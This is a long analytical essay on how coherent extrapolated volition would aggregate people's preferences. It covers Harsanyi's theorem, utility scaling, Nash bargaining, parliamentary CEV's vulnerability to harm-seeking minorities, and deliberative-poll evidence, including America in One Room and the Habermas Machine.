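A rule that uses only rankings also misses differences that matter morally. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is starving, and the machine could take a little of Peter's money to feed Paul. Paul favors this and Peter opposes it. They would also disagree this way if Paul were rich and wanted Peter's last savings for another sports car. A rule based only on who prefers what must treat the two cases alike. CEV can distinguish them because it takes into account how strong preferences are, and a starving man's preference for food is presumably stronger than a rich man's for another car.

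*Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the blogger lukeprog (2011), discusses Arrow's theorem as a problem for CEV and points to findings that the brain encodes the strength of preferences as well as their order. Economists usually measure strength by looking at choices under risk. They assign a settler's best option the value 1 and her worst the value 0. If she finds a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst exactly as good as getting her middle option for certain, her utility for the middle option is 0.7.

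This works only if her preferences meet certain conditions, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states two of them. Independence means that if she prefers one prospect to another, adding the same chance of something else to both does not change her preference. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it would decide every choice. A person who would accept no risk of breaking a sacred rule violates continuity, so a machine would misrepresent her by giving her a utility function of this kind.

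The economist John Harsanyi used such utilities in an argument for utilitarianism in 1955. As d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, present it, the theorem assumes that every individual and the moral observer who judges on behalf of all of them satisfy the conditions for a utility function. It also assumes that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities U plus a constant:

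W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

In CEV the machine takes the observer's place. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a machine which does anything other than maximise such a sum may choose something that every person opposes. Korinek and Balwit mention one alternative, a rule named after Rawls that maximises the worst-off person's utility. Suppose that one plan gives two people a utility of 0.4 each for certain, and another tosses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Both prefer the coin toss, because it gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A machine that judged each outcome by its worst-off person would pick the certain 0.4 against both people's wishes. An egalitarian could reply that the machine is right, because the coin toss is sure to leave somebody with nothing, but would then have to accept that a unanimous preference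 should sometimes be overridden.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If the machine must follow unanimous preferences, it has no reason to give anyone a negative weight, but it can still give a dissenting minority a weight of zero. The argument also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Otherwise, a group could gain influence by creating more people who agreed with it.

Amartya Sen dismissed Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical content. A reader commenting on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarised the objection by saying that Harsanyi never connected utilities of this kind with well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend him in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's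 conditions must judge by a weighted version of that sum. Sen's objection applies less to CEV than to utilitarianism, because CEV aims to give people what they would want rather than to maximise their well-being. But it still applies to the machine's measure of how strongly people care. A cautious woman and a bold man may care equally about a plan yet accept very different gambles over it, and the machine would record different utilities for them.

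Adding up how much each group values each option can break the deadlock over the planets. Suppose each group's best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0, and the groups have equal weight. Each option then scores 1 from the group that ranks it first, plus its value to the group that ranks it second. If the preservers value human settlement at 0.9 and the other two groups value their second choices at 0.5, settlement scores 1.9 and each alternative scores 1.5. The settlers win because the preservers like settlement almost as much as wilderness. The makers get their worst outcome, even though they are as numerous as each of the other groups.

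### How much one person's loss weighs against another's gain

The scale from 0 to 1 in that example was an assumption, and the outcome depends on it. Suppose that 90 people would gain 1 unit each from a plan and 10 people would lose 12 units each. The losses come to 120 and the gains to 90, so the machine rejects the plan and the minority prevails. If the utilities of the ten are multiplied by two thirds, their losses fall to 80 and the machine accepts the plan.

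| | Gain to the 90 | Loss to the 10 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten loses 12 | 90 | 120 | −30 | The plan fails |
| Each of the ten loses 8 | 90 | 80 | +10 | The plan goes ahead |

The ten rank everything as they did before and would accept the same gambles, so the machine cannot tell from their choices whether the right figure is 12 or 8. Yet the result depends on whether it counts one of their losses as more than nine of the majority's gains. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers things is not enough to avoid an impossibility like Arrow's. The rule must also compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

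One remedy is to give everyone the same range, say 24 units from the worst option on the list to the best, but then adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose each of the ten would lose 12 units under the plan. Someone then adds an option that leaves the ninety's range unchanged but that the ten find so bad that their range grows by half, to 36 units. To fit the ten's utilities into 24 units again, the machine shrinks them all by a third. Each one's loss from the plan falls to 8, and the plan goes ahead.

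This is an instance of a theorem that Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler published in 1977. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) uses it to argue that CEV remains subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem even if the strength of preferences is measured. A commenter on that post explains that the theorem applies when the machine knows utilities only up to a change of scale. Any way of fixing the scale must then give answers that either jump when preferences change slightly or differ when options are removed from the list. Equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of their range also makes the answer depend on the list.

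Another commenter points out that the theorem does not apply if utilities have real magnitudes that the machine can add. But then a "utility monster", a being whose preferences are vastly stronger than anyone else's, could outweigh everyone else. One answer, given in the discussion of the post on Harsanyi and CEV, is to multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. That would work, but choosing the number requires a judgment about how much the monster ought to count.

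Yudkowsky, commenting on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, calls the choice of scale "the big issue". He imagines dividing the gains from trade with a machine that wants only paperclips. If it got a star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he got, he would want to refuse the deal, even though it left him better off. He suggests that the scale might depend on how much matter each side's wishes affect, or on an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money. Equal budgets would stop a utility monster from buying everything, but they would also give a man who mildly prefers one future the same total claim as a woman who desperately fears it, and whether that is fair is a moral question.

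A machine that could read brains might compare the strength of people's preferences better than an economist who watches them choose. For a single person with circular preferences about pizza, Arbital suggests using her neurotransmitter activity to measure how much she would enjoy each slice. Similar measurements might show that one person suffers much more than another from the same loss. But an extrapolated preference need not be about enjoyment. A preserver may want an untouched planet that she will never see, and measuring her pleasure would not show how much that preference should count against a settler's wish for a home.

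### Preferences about other people's lives

A minority might ask for a set of decisions that belong to each person alone, rather than for weight. Sen showed in 1970 that even a small set of such decisions can conflict with the rule that a unanimous preference should prevail, a problem economists call the paradox of the Paretian liberal.

Suppose there is one dose of a drug that would let somebody live for a thousand years. Anna thinks such a long life corrupts people and wants nobody to take it. If someone must, she would rather take it herself than let Ben have it, because she trusts herself to resist its effects. Ben would like to take the dose, but he would prefer that Anna took it, because he thinks living for a few centuries would change her mind.

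| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nobody takes it | Anna takes it | Ben takes it |
| Ben | Anna takes it | Ben takes it | Nobody takes it |

If Anna alone should decide whether she takes a drug, then nobody taking it ranks above Anna taking it, because she would rather not. If Ben should likewise decide for himself, then Ben taking it ranks above nobody taking it, because he wants to. But both would rather Anna take it than Ben, so unanimity ranks Anna taking it above Ben taking it, and the three rankings form a cycle.

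A machine that protects both private choices would give Ben the dose, even though he and Anna would both prefer that she have it. A machine that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights would never choose an outcome if everyone preferred another available one, so it cannot guarantee those private choices for every combination of preferences. The programmers therefore cannot combine Harsanyi's premises with an unconditional right to a private sphere. Arbital's suggestion that the machine let people choose their own pizza toppings is easy to accept partly because few people care much what strangers eat.

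The machine could avoid the conflict by ignoring preferences about other people's lives. Anna does not want the drug for herself and Ben does, so only Ben would take it. But the machine would then also ignore the minority in Yudkowsky's earlier scenario who objected to the torture of created minds, and they were the only people who spoke for the victims. It would need some way to tell meddling from defending others, and people who disagree about values tend to disagree about where the line falls.

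Anna and Ben could also agree that she will take the drug if he gives up his claim to it. Both prefer this to what their separate rights would produce. If they agree freely, Anna has used her right to decide rather than lost it. The deal requires a way to hold her to her promise, because once Ben had given up his claim, she would prefer not to take the drug.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

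The mathematician John Nash offered a general theory of such deals in 1950. Two parties each have a utility for every possible agreement, and each gets some fixed utility, d₁ or d₂, if they fail to agree. This pair is the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of what they gain over it:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Choosing the agreement with the largest product means that no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. It also treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, and the result doesn't depend on the scale used for each party's utilities. If the machine multiplies one party's utilities by two thirds, every product shrinks by the same proportion, so the same agreement still has the largest product and no one needs to decide whether a loss is really 12 or 8.

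The drawback is that the result depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. Suppose two people divide one unit of some good and each values her share at its size. If both get nothing without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the product of their gains is u₁(1 − u₁), where u₁ is the first person's share. This product is largest when each gets 0.5. Now suppose the first can secure 0.4 by herself while the second still gets nothing. The product becomes (u₁ − 0.4)(1 − u₁). An equal split gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while a split of 0.7 to 0.3 gives the maximum, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first keeps her 0.4 and takes half of the remaining 0.6.

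Whether 0.7 to 0.3 is fair depends on where the 0.4 came from. If the first person grew it on land she had cleared, many people would think she had a claim to it. If she has an army and would seize it, she gets a larger share under Nash's formula because of that threat. Someone designing CEV could take the disagreement point to be the world as it is, or the world as it would be if nobody built the machine. They could also use a random draw for who becomes dictator, which has its own dangers.

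If the designers choose the present world, the plan that leaves ten people worse off can never go ahead unless they are compensated, whether each loses 12, 8 or a hundredth of a unit. This protects minorities very strongly, including every minority that benefits from the present arrangement. In the discussion of the post on Harsanyi and CEV, one commenter proposed that the machine should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Another objected that a man who had kidnapped and enslaved somebody would be worse off if the machine freed his captive, while the captive would be no worse off if the slavery continued. The first replied that people who expect to lose have a reason to shut the project down. That is a good reason to compensate the kidnapper if he can stop the project, but it does not show that he deserves compensation.

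The same exchange shows how bargaining can break Harsanyi's premises. One being wants most of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants it turned into staples, and neither values getting any less than that. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Any certain outcome leaves at least one of them with nothing, which is worse for that being than fighting, but a fair coin toss gives each a 50 per cent chance. The coin toss is also Nash's solution from a disagreement point of (0.3, 0.3). A machine that maximises an equally weighted sum is indifferent between the coin toss and a certain win for either being, because each gives a total of 1. If it strictly prefers the coin toss because it is fairer, its preferences violate independence and Harsanyi's theorem no longer describes it. The two beings could instead toss the coin first and then build a machine that serves the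 winner, which would satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. But the fairness would then come from their agreement to toss the coin, and the machine would give no weight to the loser's preferences.

### What more knowledge would change

Some of these conflicts depend on predictions, and a machine that knows more can remove them. Suppose that the settlers and the makers would both rather fight over the planets than share them, because each group is 80 per cent sure of winning. Both want the fight, so weak Pareto seems to require the machine to allow it. But their estimates cannot both be right. If neither would fight without a better than even chance, accurate odds would make at least one group withdraw. The post on Harsanyi and CEV therefore suggests that unanimity should refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the machine does. A commenter doubts that this always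 works, because people may start from different assumptions when they weigh evidence, and it is unclear whether anything could show one starting point to be correct.

The makers' distrust of the settlers could disappear in the same way if it rests on a prediction of what settlers will do. Anna's wish to keep the drug from Ben could also disappear if she learned that it would not corrupt him. She would then prefer that he take it rather than herself, so there would no longer be a unanimous preference, and giving Ben the dose would not create a cycle. But the machine would have no mistake to correct if a maker simply thinks that human cities spoil a planet, or if Anna disapproves of long lives as such.

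Even if the machine also knew exactly what each party would get without a deal, including the outcome of every possible war, it would not know whether a share that someone could take by force should count in her favour. A full record of everyone's brain activity would not settle whether equally intense preferences give equal claims, or whether a private choice should stand when everybody would prefer another outcome. The programmers must build answers to these questions into the initial dynamic. They should choose them early, because once the preservers, settlers and makers know their rankings, each group can calculate which scale and which disagreement point would give it the planets.

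## A minority that wants to harm others

In Parliamentary CEV, a version of the scheme, each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. They bargain as though a randomly chosen delegate would decide everything if they failed to agree. This disagreement point, a random dictator, protects small groups from large ones, but it also gives extra power to anyone who wants to hurt other people.

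### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers first designed the parliament for a single person who does not know which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Nick Bostrom (2009) considers an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Creating someone who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive, could have this effect. A person who is unsure whether the total or the average matters has no obvious way to weigh the two figures, and many other moral theories are incompatible with this kind of arithmetic.

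Bostrom suggests that someone unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Under an ordinary vote, a theory's delegates could ignore all the others if they made up 51 per cent of the parliament. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning, although the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who gives egoism 90 per cent and utilitarianism 10 per cent would then live mostly selfishly. But she might donate some of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions to get this.

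Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and call the imagined procedure proportional chances voting. They distinguish it from picking a dictator at random because the delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. They also argue that it resists fanaticism. Suppose a theory holds that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human. If a person multiplied each theory's probability by the stakes it implies, this theory could govern her life even if she thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, it has only a few delegates, however high the stakes it implies.

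### Delegates for people

Arbital applies the parliament to CEV, with people in place of moral theories. In its example, a vegan minority could protect animals by spending its limited influence on that question. Suppose that 5 per cent of people are vegans. The others value a future arranged entirely to their own taste at 1, the same future with animals protected at 0.98, and a future that a vegan designed alone at 0.5. Without a deal, they have a 95 per cent chance of the first future and a 5 per cent chance of the third, which is worth 0.975 to them. They do slightly better, at 0.98, if they agree to protect the animals in return for the vegans' votes on everything else. The vegans do much better, because without a deal the animals have only a 5 per cent chance of protection.

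The same reasoning applies to the 51 per cent who would mildly enjoy seeing everyone else suffer. Their victims' delegates would have a 49 per cent chance of deciding the future, so a majority that hardly cares about its plan would drop it to avoid that risk.

This protection depends on the delegates having a false belief about how the parliament counts their votes. Newberry and Ord stipulate this belief, and admit that members of a real parliament would find out the truth. CEV is supposed to follow what people would want if they knew more, so it is odd for their delegates not to know this. If the delegates knew how votes were counted, the majority would have no reason to bargain.

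### How a wish to harm becomes power

Thomas Cederborg points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that the draw also strengthens the bargaining position of people whose wishes frighten everyone else. A reader's review of his post gives a small example with some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking the others. Suppose the other four value having the cake at 1 and a severe beating at −10. Without an agreement, they have a four in five chance of the cake and a one in five chance of the beating, for an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. They would rather give the sadist all the cake, and would even put up with a mild beating.

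Yudkowsky puts the problem in numbers for the whole of humanity. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves. For each of the others, a good future is worth +1, Hell is worth −100 and getting nothing is worth 0. The majority's expectation from the draw is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The majority would rather get nothing than face the draw, so it would let the 1 per cent have the entire future in return for being left alone. More generally, if a fraction p of people want Hell, and Hell is H times as bad as a good future is good, the majority would give up to p(1 + H) of the future to avoid the draw. If H is 100, each harm-seeker could therefore claim up to 101 times an equal share. This works only if the wish to harm is genuine, because a bluffing delegate would not create Hell if the draw picked him.

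−0.01 is the worst deal that the majority would accept, and the delegates might settle on a better one. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a weighted form of Nash's formula that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. The weights here would be 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose that the harm-seekers assign a value of 1 both to owning the whole future and to Hell for everyone else, and 0 to a future that belongs to the majority. The formula then gives these results.

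| How many times as bad Hell is | Majority's expectation from the draw | Share of the future the majority keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 98% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 89% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 0% |

The harm-seekers get 2 per cent of the future at a hundred to one, twice their share of the population, and all of it at ten thousand to one. A gentler bargaining rule therefore reduces their advantage but doesn't remove it.

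When the draw is worth −99.01 to the majority, they would also accept a guaranteed severe punishment instead. Cederborg's own thought experiment is similar. A tiny group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the machine to hurt them as much as it can. The fanatics would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates would make the same trade because they would do almost anything to avoid the maximum, so nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment.

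The lesser punishment can still be extremely bad if a clever machine could invent something far worse. Cederborg imagines that the machine creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures each mind for 10¹⁵ subjective years. He assumes that every delegate represents a person perfectly, so better extrapolation would not help. But the argument requires the fanatics to hold out for nearly the worst punishment that the heretics would accept, and a rule like Nash's might give the fanatics less.

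Newberry and Ord's defence against fanaticism does not cover this case. In their parliament, a theory gains no influence by placing great weight on insects, but a delegate gains a lot of influence if the other delegates dread what he wants. Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that delegates for one person's moral theories rarely want to hurt each other, but that some people among billions will certainly want to hurt others.

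Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not name another disagreement point in the note, so how the vegan minority would get its way remains unresolved there.

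### A man with one wish

Instead of bargaining, the designers could add up people's utilities, which requires no disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one method of this kind for moral uncertainty, though they do not think the matter clear-cut. Adding utilities requires a common scale. Variance normalisation provides one by rescaling each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across all the options. Newberry and Ord describe the aim of such methods as giving each theory an "equal say", and cite research that found variance the most promising way to do this.

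Cederborg's second objection is that this method, when applied between people, could let one man determine the future. In Cederborg's example, Bob wants a particular successor AI to take complete control as soon as possible, and he finds every other option equally worthless. An ordinary person, by contrast, would be nearly as happy with many slight variations on her favourite future, and would find many variations on her worst future nearly as bad.

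Suppose first that there are 100 options. Bob gives his favourite a value of 1 and the other 99 a value of 0, so the standard deviation of his utilities (the square root of their variance) is about 0.1. An ordinary person gives half of the options 1 and the other half 0, so her standard deviation is 0.5. The machine multiplies Bob's utilities by about 10 and the ordinary person's by 2 to make both standard deviations equal to 1. Bob's favourite is now worth about 10 to him, and each person who hates it loses 2, so he can outvote four of them.

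His weight grows with the square root of the number of options. To outvote 8 billion people who all consider his option the worst possible, he would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. A superintelligence would have far more options than that to consider. Cederborg describes a set of possible successor AIs that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of only two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ options.

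Bob wins because he is indifferent between almost all outcomes. He doesn't have to be cruel or feared. Someone choosing between moral theories usually has only a few actions to consider, so a theory with preferences like Bob's would gain little. The machine could shorten its own list by treating similar options as one, but it would need a rule about which differences matter, and Bob cares more about a tiny difference between two successor AIs than about anything else.

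Giving everyone the same range from worst to best would stop Bob, because his favourite would count for no more than anyone else's. It would also defeat the 1 per cent who want Hell, since their gain would be much smaller than the majority's loss. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result, which is the same fault that decided the case of the ten people who objected to a plan.

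### Whether there would be any such people

People who want to harm everyone else may be too rare to matter. If one person in a million wanted Hell and Hell were a hundred times as bad as a good future is good, even the hardest bargaining would win such people only about 0.01 per cent of the future. That ratio is only illustrative, though, and the real one depends on what a superintelligence could invent. For one in a million to take everything, Hell would have to be about a million times as bad under the hardest bargaining, or a trillion times under the weighted formula.

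A machine might also learn to create joy as intense as the worst suffering. If that brought the ratio down to one to one, harm-seekers who made up 1 per cent of the population could win at most 2 per cent of the future. But the ratio measures how strongly people want things, and many people would refuse to endure a day of torture for a day of joy, however intense.

Cederborg considers it common to believe that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. Many people who believe this think God will punish heretics, which is different from wanting a machine to do it. Extrapolation would probably change the views of others. Someone who wants heretics punished because he thinks God commands it would presumably stop wanting this if he learned there was no such command. CEV is also supposed to leave out hatreds that people disown.

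However, these corrections would have to be almost complete. Suppose that 5 per cent of people begin as harm-seekers and extrapolation changes 99 per cent of them. The remaining 0.05 per cent of people could still gain control of the whole future through hard bargaining if Hell were two thousand times as bad as a good future is good. Some of them might hold, as a basic moral conviction, that certain people ought to suffer, in which case the machine would have no factual mistake to correct.

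The programmers could instead exclude such people from the extrapolation base, and few others would object. But it is hard to decide where to stop, because the advantage is a matter of degree. Someone who would do minor harm as dictator can demand a minor concession, so if the programmers exclude only those who would create Hell, people who are merely vindictive still have an advantage. A filter strict enough to remove everyone with a grudge might leave very few people in the base. Arbital's fallback would probably discard the fanatics' volitions, since they disregard other people's welfare, but it applies only if the contributors have already rejected everyone's CEV.

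### Choosing another disagreement point

Changing what happens when bargaining fails addresses the cause more directly, because harm-seekers get their power from the chance of winning the draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories do not literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The designer has to choose a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results, and someone designing CEV has much the same freedom.

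Telling the delegates that the option with the most votes wins would remove the harm-seekers' threat, but also the minority's protection. A majority of 51 per cent could again do whatever it liked.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the "anti-utopia point", at which each party gets its own worst available outcome. For the majority this is Hell, while for the harm-seekers it is a good future that belongs to everyone else. The majority would then bargain from a certainty of −100 instead of a 1 per cent chance of −100, and would get nothing under the weighted formula even when Hell is only a hundred times as bad.

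Another repair keeps the draw but lets delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. This rules out Hell, but Cederborg objects that it rules out everything else too, because among billions of people, any action the machine takes will make somebody worse off, and so will inaction. Compared with a world in which nobody built the machine, though, inaction would make nobody worse off, so the machine could at least switch itself off. It could probably do little more, since a man who hates everyone else would be worse off whenever it helped them.

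The most promising choice is to start the bargaining from the world as it would be without the machine and not give each person a veto over every action. Harm-seekers could then threaten only what they can already do. If both sides would otherwise get almost nothing, the weighted formula gives 1 per cent of the future to 1 per cent of the people. However, this starting point may entitle a kidnapper to compensation for freeing his captive. It also leaves open what people may do with their shares. A harm-seeker could use his to create minds and torture them, which would give everyone who cared about those minds a reason to offer him more to stop. The agreement would have to forbid this to prevent him from regaining some of the power he lost under the new starting point.

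### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg argues that the problem arises because an ordinary person lacks influence over what a superintelligence comes to want for him. If it wants to hurt such a person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, it will probably get around any restrictions on its behaviour, for example by hurting whatever he cares about.

In 2023 Cederborg proposed a rule to give Steve this influence. The machine would ignore any preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the machine considering it. The same rule would apply to everyone. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates would have no reason to accept a lesser one. Cederborg later generalised the rule to require that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the machine adopts. He considers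 this necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient.

Cederborg also argues that an AI that does what a group wants cannot meet the requirement. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who does not. They agree about everything else, all feel equally strongly, and have no views about autonomy. The AI could change Dave without side effects. If it does, it adopts a preference about him over which he had no influence, and if it doesn't, it fails to do what the group wants. Cederborg compares the group to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die. Doing what the man wants would kill every cell in his body, and doing what a group wants may likewise be bad for its members.

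Who would write the rule sparing Dave matters more than whether the machine would still deserve the name CEV. A democracy can have a constitution that protects individuals, but the programmers would have to add this protection themselves, and Yudkowsky refused to let them write a bill of rights. The rule would do better than most rights on his test of advice from an enemy, because even a fanatic has a reason to want protection from other sects that consider him a heretic.

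But the exception for concern weakens the protection. Suppose everyone wants to change Dave because they worry about his joints. The 2023 rule would count their wish without asking him, so he would still lose. A fanatic might also sincerely believe that punishment saves a heretic's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude the fanatics' wishes, but then the programmers must decide what well-being is.

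They could delete the exception and require approval every time. A mother's wish that her son stop taking heroin would then count only if he approved. He probably would approve once his volition was extrapolated, so the change may do little harm in such cases. It would do more harm to someone who, even after extrapolation, did not care what happened to him, because the machine would have to ignore the wishes of everyone who did care.

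Wishes about wrongdoers are harder. A woman whose former husband beat her may want the machine to keep him away. He would not approve, and her wish does not express concern for him. The machine could treat it as a wish about her own safety, but then the fanatic could describe his as a wish to live in a universe without happy heretics. One possible test is whether the person would be satisfied if she got what she wanted and the other person was no worse off. The woman would be content if she were safe and her former husband were happy somewhere else. Someone who wants a rich man's money to feed the starving would be content if the food came from another source. The fanatic would not be content, because he wants the suffering itself. Under this test, the machine would count wishes for protection and ignore wishes for retribution, so people who believe that murderers deserve to suffer even when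 it serves no other purpose would have no say on that question.

The machine would still count most concern for third parties. It would count the 20 per cent's objection to torturing created minds, because they care about the well-being of those minds. But it would also count the majority's wish to allow the torture, unless the programmers extended the rule to minds with no delegate in the parliament.

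Even that extension might not stop Bob if the machine used variance normalisation. Suppose his only wish is to turn the solar system into a single crystal. This would kill everyone, but the wish is not about any person. The programmers could extend the rule again to cover every preference whose satisfaction would affect somebody. But almost every preference about the future affects somebody, so if each person could have such preferences ignored, the machine could do very little for anyone.

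## What happens to minority views in real groups

How often a machine would need such protections depends on how many people still disagree after extrapolation. Yudkowsky expects that more knowledge, longer thought and growing up farther together would settle many disputes. Nobody can test this on extrapolated people, but political scientists have given ordinary voters more information and a wider mix of people to talk to for a few days, and two philosophers have surveyed colleagues who spend their careers on such questions. Other researchers have worked out what happens to minority preferences when engineers train an AI on many people's judgements at once.

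### A weekend of briefing and argument

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then repeat the survey. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend.

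Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans began at opposite ends on 26 of them. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of these 26, and Fishkin and colleagues report that the change was statistically significant on 19. Four of the proposals show how the averages moved.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
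|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

In all four cases both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed when the party that began further away moved more. This looks more like a response to arguments than like splitting the difference, which is encouraging for CEV. But averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap only fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so roughly three quarters of the disagreement remained.

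After discussion, support for the savings bonds fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 per cent among Republicans. A Democrat who supported the bonds throughout was in her party's majority on Thursday but had few allies in either party by Sunday. Extrapolation is supposed to change people's minds when they notice a real flaw in a policy, such as its cost. The ratings don't show whether that happened here or whether the discussion turned most supporters away from a good idea.

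The control group received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the two and found little or no change among people who only received information. If extrapolation works similarly, the clause about growing up farther together may reduce disagreement more than the clause about knowing more, and Baum's warning about groupthink becomes more serious. The organisers tried to limit groupthink by holding no votes and collecting final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so dissenters in Dallas never had to announce that they still disagreed.

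Only registered voters could take part, so the sample contained no undocumented immigrants. Even so, Republican support for requiring them to go home before applying for legal residence fell from 79 to 40 per cent. This is some evidence that people without a vote can gain when voters reflect, as Yudkowsky hopes. However, many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences came up in the discussions. Beings whom no participant knows would lack this advantage.

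Most of the change in participants' views did not last. In a follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Measured against the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to "wash out". But participants remained more engaged in politics, and a year later their voting intentions differed from the control group's.

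The follow-up does not show which opinion is closer to a person's volition. If participants went back to their old views because they had forgotten the arguments, an extrapolated person who forgot nothing would presumably keep the new views. But participants may instead have been swayed by friendly company and recovered their own judgement at home. Four days of discussion is also a very short distance in Yudkowsky's sense, and the remaining three quarters of the gap might shrink or grow over a longer distance.

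### Group statements that a machine wrote

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of deliberation, in which people never talk to each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already old by then.

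In a typical session, about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule that very similar drafts could not distort. Participants ranked the statements it returned, wrote private critiques of the winner, and ranked a new set that took the critiques into account. They preferred the revised winner to the original about two-thirds of the time.

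Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group that split three to two scored 20, and a unanimous one scored 100. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, the average score rose by about eight points. One person switching to the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the rise corresponds to about one switch in every five discussions. Another 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, did not converge.

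To measure the minority's influence on the text, Tessler and colleagues also used a language-analysis program to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. With the minority's opinions set at 0 and the majority's at 1, the typical first statement lay at 0.71, which gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to its share of the group. After the critiques, the typical statement lay at 0.64, which raised the minority's weight to 0.36.

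On balance, the participants themselves moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority could thus gain ground in the statement while losing members. This might be fair, since people who see their objection taken seriously have less reason to hold out, but it might also be a gentle form of pressure. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority, which is evidence that mere exposure to those statements did not cause the shift.

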